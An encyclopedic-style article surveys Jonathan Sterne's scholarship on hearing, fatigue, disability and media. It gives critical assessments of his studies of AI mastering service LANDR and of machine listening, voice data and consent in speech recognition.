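Sterne concluded that modern cities suit people who are slightly hard of hearing, because cinemas, bars, aircraft, sports grounds and the hand dryers in public toilets are all so loud. Health campaigns assume that people damage their hearing because they don't know the risk, an approach he thought worked about as well as lecturing smokers. He asked what people get in return for the damage.

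His answer was "audile scarification", a term he based on anthropologists' studies of scarring, tattooing and piercing. In some societies people change their bodies to enter a group or a stage of life. Sterne argued that loud places work similarly, because people who put up with the noise can take part in what happens there. He quoted musicians and sound engineers on loudness as a way of being together. He used "consent" in the sense of the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, for whom it meant something closer to going along with the way things are. He did not claim that anyone agrees to the damage as they might agree to surgery.

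The chapter also examines 120 decibels, the figure people often cite for unbearable or magnificent loudness. Sterne found it less exact than it seems, because pain does not necessarily begin there and regular exposure to quieter sounds also erodes hearing.

Sterne was right that "normal" and "impaired" are not opposites, and that international standards treat some hearing loss as normal. The idea that this loss helps people cope with noise is less convincing because, as he acknowledged, changes in hearing can bring tinnitus, a constant phantom sound, or hyperacusis, a sensitivity to sound that makes loud places harder to bear. The scarification argument better explains why people keep going to loud concerts than how the damage could benefit them.

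### Fatigue as a presence

The last full chapter begins with "spoon theory", which the blogger Christine Miserandino invented to explain chronic illness to a friend. She collected spoons in a café and said that a sick person starts the day with a limited number of them. Showering uses one and breakfast uses another, and by evening there may be too few left to see friends. The image spread widely, and some of Sterne's students used it without seeming to regard themselves as disabled.

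Sterne admired it but objected to its picture of fatigue as an empty tank. He found the same picture in factory management, where employers wanted more work from tired bodies, and in nineteenth-century exchanges between studies of metal fatigue and human fatigue. He called these "depletionist" models. They fit ordinary tiredness, which goes away with rest, but fit chronic fatigue badly because rest does not cure it. In nearly every other context, disability scholars had also rejected the idea of disability as a lack.

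Sterne proposed treating fatigue as something a person has, an idea he found in the early work of the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas and in mid-twentieth-century existential psychology. His political example was a protest in Washington, where officials told protesters they could stay on the National Mall but could not sleep there. Eventually the protesters fell asleep. Sterne saw this as a state of "already having refused", since nobody had to decide anything. He wanted a politics in which completely exhausted people keep their dignity and rights without having to assert themselves.

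When Sterne gave talks on the subject, listeners nearly always asked how to get more spoons. He thought this was the wrong question, though it is a reasonable one for an exhausted person to ask. His alternative explains why a weekend off may change nothing and gives an employer less reason to suspect laziness, but it offers less to someone looking for relief.

Studying fatigue also poses a problem of method. In *Glasses for the Voice*, Zeavin points to Sterne's admission that people in deep fatigue can't describe it and afterwards find it hard to imagine. Sterne finished the chapter while exhausted by a cancer drug, but this did not solve the problem. The book's warning about first-person evidence applies to his own account as well.

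### How far one person's experience can go

Sterne drew on his own experience in *Diminished Faculties*, but he told Nieminen that the book is "not meant as a universal theory" and that readers may change its ideas or abandon them. He also declined to call it autoethnography, the study of a culture through one's own life, because he had not done the systematic research that ethnography requires. Di Placido notes in a review of the book that its closing guide, which imitates a product manual, includes a liability warning that the theory does not fit every impairment.

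Some of the book's claims are less modest, such as the one Dayal quotes, that impairment is "always already there" in experience. The example of Sterne's own voice could not establish this alone, but he also draws on his work on telephone engineering and hearing loss. If nearly everyone is impaired, however, the word does little to identify who needs help. Sterne would reply that people are impaired in different ways, and that he never wanted impairment to replace disability as a political category.

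In *Normal Impairments* (2022), a review for the Montreal Review of Books, Jon Victor asks whether people can share any experience at all if, as Sterne writes, there is no unified "we". Sterne later told Nieminen, in answer to much the same question, that people need enough alignment to understand one another, but not universal agreement. He did not understand Remi Yergeau's *Authoring Autism* on first reading, but he worked at it and came to love it.

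The anthropologist Michele Friedner told Sterne that he had tried to be an unreliable narrator and failed, and he thought she was probably right. His doubts about memory are sincere, but he argues with the confidence of an experienced scholar. Magda Szarota, quoted on the publisher's page for Sterne's *Diminished Faculties*, asks researchers to test the theory outside North America. Sterne left that to others. This work matters because noise, medical insurance and disability law vary between countries.

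Éditions de la Philharmonie is soon to publish Jean-François Caro's French translation of *Diminished Faculties* as *À mon corps défaillant*. The title, roughly "with my failing body", puns on a French idiom for doing something reluctantly. The online magazine AOC published the book's closing guide in advance on 10 October 2026.

### Tuning Time

Sterne's work with Mara Mills put disabled people at the centre of media history. In their 2017 essay "Dismediation", they argued that media and disability had shaped each other from the start, and rejected the optimistic view that media repair a deficient body. Their unfinished *Tuning Time* applies this approach to the speed of recorded sound.

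On a record or tape, speed and pitch change together. A ten-minute recording played at double speed lasts five minutes, and every note rises by an octave, which makes speech squeaky and hard to follow. Time stretching changes the length of a recording without changing its pitch, while pitch shifting changes the pitch and keeps the length.

Blind people had a practical reason to want the two separated. Sighted readers can skim a page, but a Talking Book, a recording made for blind readers, goes at the narrator's pace. According to Sound & Science's *Publication Companions*, Mills and Sterne trace these readers' demand for faster listening to the 1930s and argue that it drove later work on time stretching with magnetic tape. Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Tuning Time* also lists physicists, musicians, speech researchers and forensics experts among those interested. The history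 extends to Auto-Tune, the audiobook service Audible and the music program Ableton Live. Sterne told Clare that it would also include students who sped up recorded lectures during the pandemic.

Mills and Sterne published two samples of the book in 2020, "Aural Speed Reading" in the journal *PMLA* and "Second Rate" in the magazine *Triple Canopy*. Sterneworks lists both. The book has no announced publication date, and in November 2026 it was still not on the *Books* list on Sterne's website.

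## Artificial intelligence in music and speech

Sterne's other unfinished book, *The Sound of AI*, continued several years of research on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. He distrusted the label "artificial intelligence". In *COMS 611*, the syllabus for a graduate seminar on sound and AI, Sterne (2022) wrote that the term sometimes refers to real technologies, sometimes to claims about technologies or industries, and sometimes to exploitative social relationships that pass for automation. He wanted to show students that they could analyse these systems without an engineering degree, and he encouraged them to play with one, though this did not count towards their grade.

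### Three records and an algorithm

LANDR is a Montreal company that has mastered music online since 2014. Mastering adjusts a finished recording one last time before release so that it plays well on different equipment. An engineer adjusts the balance of high and low frequencies, the loudness and the stereo sound. With LANDR, a customer uploads a song and picks one of three "intensities", and the software masters it within minutes.

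Sterne and Elena Razlogova, a historian at Concordia University, studied the firm LANDR and published articles about it in 2019 and 2021. They interviewed its co-founder Justin Evans, visited its offices and talked to musicians, engineers and current and former staff. Sterne was mixing three records at the time, so he ran them all through LANDR. He also took two of them to human engineers, Harris Newman in Montreal and Freddy Knop in Berlin.

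LANDR charged between US$4 and US$25 a month for unlimited mastering, though the cheapest usable plan probably cost $9. Engineers at Newman and Knop's level charged $75 to $150 per hour or per track, so an eight-song album could cost $600 to $1,200. The most famous studios charged up to $6,000 a record.

One of Sterne's songs had a distorted bass solo. LANDR treated the sudden rise in low frequencies as a fault and made the solo less prominent. Many of its customers mix at home, in rooms where they can't hear bass properly, so a sudden rise in bass in an uploaded song is more likely to be a mistake than a solo. Sterne spent several hours trying to get around this, but when he made the bass louder, LANDR reduced it more. Knop, who plays bass, noticed the solo immediately and brought it out in a few minutes.

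LANDR added an option for whole albums in 2018. Sterne tried it on the record that Knop had mastered. The option set every song to the same loudness, so an acoustic ballad sounded louder than a heavy rock song.

Human engineers sometimes decide that a recording needs no changes. LANDR always changes something, because Evans's team found in tests that users didn't trust it otherwise. Working with people also taught Sterne things he could use elsewhere. Newman's advice about low frequencies improved Sterne's later mixes, so Knop had less to fix. LANDR gave no explanations, and Sterne thought he could only learn from it how to make better mixes for LANDR.

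These tests relied on one listener, who knew which version was which and had worked with Newman before, so they provide little evidence about which masters the public would prefer. But a band that records a bass solo wants people to hear it, and LANDR had no way to take that into account.

Musicians in Montreal were more relaxed about LANDR than its critics were. Nick Schofield, an electronic musician, used it for an unfunded album and went to human engineers when he had a grant. None of the musicians Razlogova talked to thought it was illegitimate for a band with little money to use the service.

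### Why LANDR could master but not mix

The company began as MixGenius, which tried to automate mixing, the earlier stage in which an engineer combines separate recordings of instruments and voices. Sterne and Razlogova (2021) explain in *Tuning sound for infrastructures* why this attempt failed. A song can have any number of tracks, and the right volume for a guitar depends on the genre, the arrangement and what the band wants. Evans told them the necessary dataset seemed so large that the problem would be almost impossible to solve. His investors also expected quick results.

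Mastering was easier because it starts with one stereo recording and ends with another. Record companies had archives of songs before and after mastering, all in standard formats. These archives suited supervised machine learning, in which software learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs. According to Evans, LANDR got such pairs from a record company, trained its software on some and tested it on others. Customers' uploads later became its most important source of data. LANDR also hired engineers as consultants, and for film studios it combined the software with a human engineer.

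Sterne and Razlogova thought LANDR probably used machine learning only to analyse a song, then picked the closest match from ready-made settings. Sterne submitted the same file on different days and got what seemed to be the same result. Larry Crane, editor of the recording magazine *Tape Op*, matched LANDR's sound in a few minutes with ordinary tools.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trained neural network can also give the same output every time it receives the same input, and Crane's test shows only that the result was simple to imitate. The better evidence is that they found no patent or engineering paper describing successful mastering by machine learning alone, though they admit that LANDR's secrecy prevented them from knowing.

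In their account, LANDR needed not only an algorithm but also comparable data, commercial releases that already sounded fairly alike, machine learning methods from other fields, and a mastering industry that most musicians knew little about. None of these was enough alone. They use this history to argue against the idea that AI will inevitably take over every creative task. It shows that automation depends on circumstances, but not that those circumstances were unusual. CloudBounce and Izotope began applying machine learning to mastering at about the same time, which suggests that someone was likely to do it once the conditions were in place.

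### Changing the job to fit the machine

Sterne and Razlogova's main claim is that LANDR automated mastering partly by redefining it. For Newman, mastering meant making the songs on an album work together, including the pauses and fades between them. LANDR mostly handled single songs and left pauses and fades to the customer. Anyone who accepted this narrower definition could agree that LANDR did the job. Newman's definition itself came from the CD era, and engineers had mastered single songs long before that.

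An Atlanta hip-hop producer, called Luke in the paper, sold beats for rappers to perform over and ran them through the mastering service LANDR to make them stand out. Mastering normally comes after a rapper has added vocals. LANDR made Luke's beats louder, which left less room for a voice. If every producer did this, clients might come to expect it, and people who had never paid for mastering would have to start. The paper compares this to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's work on household appliances, which saved effort but raised standards of cleanliness. Luke is only one producer, so his case shows how LANDR could raise standards in a similar way, but not how often it does.

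LANDR's effect on jobs was mixed. One engineer left a college teaching post to help the company with electronic dance music, and it laid him off once he had trained the software. He then built a successful business, and some of his clients came to him because they disliked LANDR's results. None of the mastering engineers the researchers met saw the company as a threat. Most were established, though, and the researchers thought it might eventually take work from people at the bottom of the trade.

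Sterne also collected examples of hype. At a music trade show in January 2019, a man demonstrating Izotope's mastering software told the audience that it was "doing some machine learning" while they waited. When Sterne questioned him afterwards, he conceded that the software was processing the sound like any other program. Engineers may have used machine learning to design it, but it was not learning anything during the demonstration.

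Evans predicted that all music would end up "in the big data cloud eventually". Sterne and Razlogova reply that much historical, non-Western and unlicensed music will stay outside commercial databases. They also point out that LANDR improved at the genres its customers uploaded and would not invest in others.

### The acousmatic question

Sterne next turned to machine listening, the operations that computers perform on audio, such as recognising speech or identifying a speaker. He worked with Mehak Sawhney, a doctoral student at McGill who was researching audio surveillance in India. Both appear in *Making Orchestras Speak/Making Machines Listen*, a podcast by the music theorist Morrison (2022). In it, Sterne explains that the software turns sound into data, and that whether the sound is a voice is "sort of secondary". Researchers disagree about whether computers listen at all, a question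 Sterne took up in the essay *Is Machine Listening Listening?* (2022).

*The Acousmatic Question and the Will to Datafy* (Sterne and Sawhney, 2022) starts from the work of the musicologist Nina Sun Eidsheim. Her "acousmatic question" is the one listeners ask when they hear a voice, "Who is this?" Eidsheim argues that no one can answer it from the voice alone, because listeners supply much of the answer themselves. They assign a race even to Vocaloid, a program that synthesises singing. Her argument agrees with Sterne's view in *Diminished Faculties* that people hear more of an inner self in a voice than is there.

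Sterne and Sawhney ask what happens when people hand the question to machines. Their argument has five steps:

1. Machine listening treats a voice as a store of information about the speaker's words, identity, mood, honesty or health.
2. A voice does not always contain this information, so the software can only make a statistical guess.
3. When the software works badly for some accents or languages, companies and many ethicists call for more recordings of those speakers.
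4. Companies and governments collect recordings on their own terms, often from people who can't realistically refuse.
5. Calls for inclusion therefore help to expand a system that classifies and tracks people, and make its growth look both generous and inevitable.

They call the drive behind this expansion the "will to datafy", and they criticize this desire to turn ever more of the world into data whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. They would object even to an unbiased dataset, because they oppose corporations and states classifying voices at all.

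The second step is much stronger for some uses than for others. No tone of voice proves that someone is lying, but speech does contain words that software can transcribe. The argument also moves quickly from recognising speech to tracking speakers. A company may do both with the same recording, but the argument needs evidence that it does.

### Marathi recordings and Mobile Vaani

Engineers call a language "low-resource" when they have too little data to build good speech software for it. In a 2020 project, researchers collected Marathi speech from residents of a tribal village, residents of slums in a small city and university students in Mumbai. They found that the low-income groups' recordings were comparable in quality to the high-income group's. Some participants had no access to a smartphone or the internet.

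Sterne and Sawhney describe this as soft coercion, because unemployed people have good reason to accept the work and little reason to think about their rights to the recordings. They add that the benefits will never reach the participants. The details about poverty and lack of phones come from the project's own paper. Sterne and Sawhney infer what the participants thought about the bargain and whether they will ever benefit, and do not report asking any participants.

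Their preferred alternative is Mobile Vaani, an Indian service for people with low incomes or limited literacy. Users ring a number and hang up, and the service calls them back with a spoken menu for finding information. It works on a basic phone, requires no registration and collects no personal details. Most of its income other than grants and donations comes from running campaigns for civil society organisations on subjects such as maternal health.

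Mobile Vaani shows that a voice service can be useful without analysing anyone's speech, but it cannot replace speech recognition for someone who wants to dictate a letter. Sterne and Sawhney also rely largely on the organisation's own manifesto as evidence of its good intentions, yet they read a commercial company's terms with much more suspicion.

### What Otter.ai's terms say

That company was Otter.ai, a Californian transcription business that had raised more than $63 million in venture capital by April 2021. It supplied automatic captions for Zoom, the video meeting service that McGill and many other universities used during the pandemic. Sterne and Sawhney accuse it of creating voice profiles of millions of speakers and claiming to own them. Such a profile, or "voiceprint", is a set of measurements that supposedly identifies a person as a fingerprint does, though forensic scientists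 disagree about what counts as a voiceprint.

Otter's terms of service from April 2021 support part of this accusation. Customers kept ownership of what they uploaded and could delete it, but they got no rights in the "Machine Learning" that Otter generated while providing the service. The company defined machine learning to include improving its algorithms while it processed users' recordings. In *We Otter Not*, a sound piece about speaker identification, Sterne quotes another clause that let the company collect and analyse data about how people used the service.

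None of the quoted clauses mentions voiceprints. Sterne and Sawhney infer them from the ownership clause and from transcripts that label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". But software can tell speakers apart within one meeting without keeping profiles that would identify them in the next. Otter's terms gave it plenty of freedom, and it may have kept such profiles, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

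Otter said that machines did all its transcription. Sterne and Sawhney thought it likely that poorly paid workers corrected some of it, because other researchers had found such workers in many supposedly automated services. They acknowledged that they could not be certain.

For *We Otter Not*, Sterne waited until he had posted grades, then asked 14 students for permission to use the sound of their voices but not their words. Six agreed. He concludes that Otter would not have millions of voices if it followed the same rules of consent. This doesn't quite follow, since six in 14 of a very large group is still a large number of people. But the experiment does show that people who speak in an online class have not necessarily agreed to every later use of their voices.

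### Captions and control

Sterne and Sawhney themselves raise the hardest case for their argument, which is live captions. These are essential for many people who are hard of hearing or have ADHD, and they help people listening in a second language. Sterne turned on automatic captions in his own courses in 2020–21, after explaining the problems to his students.

He and Sawhney answer that universities could pay human transcribers, which Zoom also allowed. Human transcribers would often produce better captions, particularly for deaf participants. But hiring them for every class would be expensive, and they are poorly suited to private conversations between friends. Refusing automatic captions would mostly burden the people who need them.

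A better answer is captioning that doesn't give a company the speakers' voices. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program that people can run on their own computers. A student can use it to transcribe a lecture without sending the lecturer's voice to anyone. However, OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, so consent is still a question, though now more for the people in those recordings than for the people in the classroom.

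Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves, built speech recognition for their language and kept control of the recordings. Under Sterne and Sawhney's critique of the "will to datafy", this kind of new data should be suspect, yet the community collected it for its own purposes. Sterne and Sawhney could accept the project, since they object to corporate and state extraction and not to useful speech technology. But it shows that expanding a dataset need not serve corporate or state interests, and that ownership matters more than their five steps suggest.

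### What later technology has changed

In 2019 Sterne and Razlogova wrote that AI had not yet produced a major change in culture, and in 2021 they noted that AI composition had not happened on a large commercial scale. Both judgements are out of date. Services such as Suno and Udio turn a written request into a complete song, with the voices and instruments already mixed. RoEx, a British company, has also launched an automatic mixing service, so mixing is no longer the barrier it was for MixGenius.

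Song generators get around that barrier in a way that fits Sterne and Razlogova's theory. They learn from finished recordings, which come in a few standard formats, and avoid the endless variety of separate tracks. Sterne and Razlogova also argued that software cannot discover genre, because genre depends on social habits as well as sound. That argument was less successful, since people can now ask for a bossa nova and get one. Genre labels still depend on how people use them, but software can learn from that use.

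Their prediction about mastering engineers has held up longer. In Music 3.0's *Why AI Can’t Replace A Mastering Engineer*, Jonathan Wyner says that AI has not meaningfully affected his client work, though he once tried to replace himself with it. He is an established engineer, so his experience is little evidence about beginners. LANDR has also survived. In *How a Mastering Engineer Works With (and Without) AI*, Herstand (2025) interviewed Daniel Rowland, an audio engineer and LANDR vice-president.

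Sterne and Sawhney printed an Otter transcript of one of their meetings that was full of nonsense and did not make clear how many people were talking. Current speech recognition systems make far fewer such mistakes, and fully automatic transcription is routine, so there is less reason to suspect that a person secretly typed a good transcript. Better accuracy does not weaken their objection to surveillance, because a system that can recognize more speech can also monitor more of it.

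They wrote that there was no evidence that machine listening could detect emotions or lies. Their warning about lie detection is still valid, but the claim about emotion was too broad. Software can label acted anger or sadness in test recordings much better than chance, although recognising a performance of anger is different from detecting what someone feels.

James Parker belongs to the research project Machine Listening, which interviewed Sterne and Razlogova in August 2022. In *The Planetization of Machine Listening*, Parker (2025) examines how conservationists use machine listening to monitor animals and their surroundings, and considers its continued expansion there "extremely likely". He bases this partly on current incentives in the field, which is compatible with Sterne's objection to treating technology as destiny. In the dissertation *Machine Listening, Unsettled*, which also deals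 with Indigenous technology, Neville (2026) argues that innovators repeatedly push technologies onto people without listening to or consulting them.

### The Sound of AI

Sterne planned *The Sound of AI* as part of a larger project on how AI shapes the sound and look of media. His main interest was AI in signal processing, which, according to McGill University, researchers had paid less attention to than automated decisions. He particularly wanted to work with people affected by large media companies, including those building alternatives. His students and colleagues are continuing the project through historical research, fieldwork and technical analysis.

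The book will also support calls for stricter regulation of AI and the media industries. Sterne's earlier studies suggest where such rules might start. The rules could let musicians who upload songs to LANDR decide whether the company may learn from those songs, and could give people who speak in a meeting the right to see and delete any profile a company makes of their voices.
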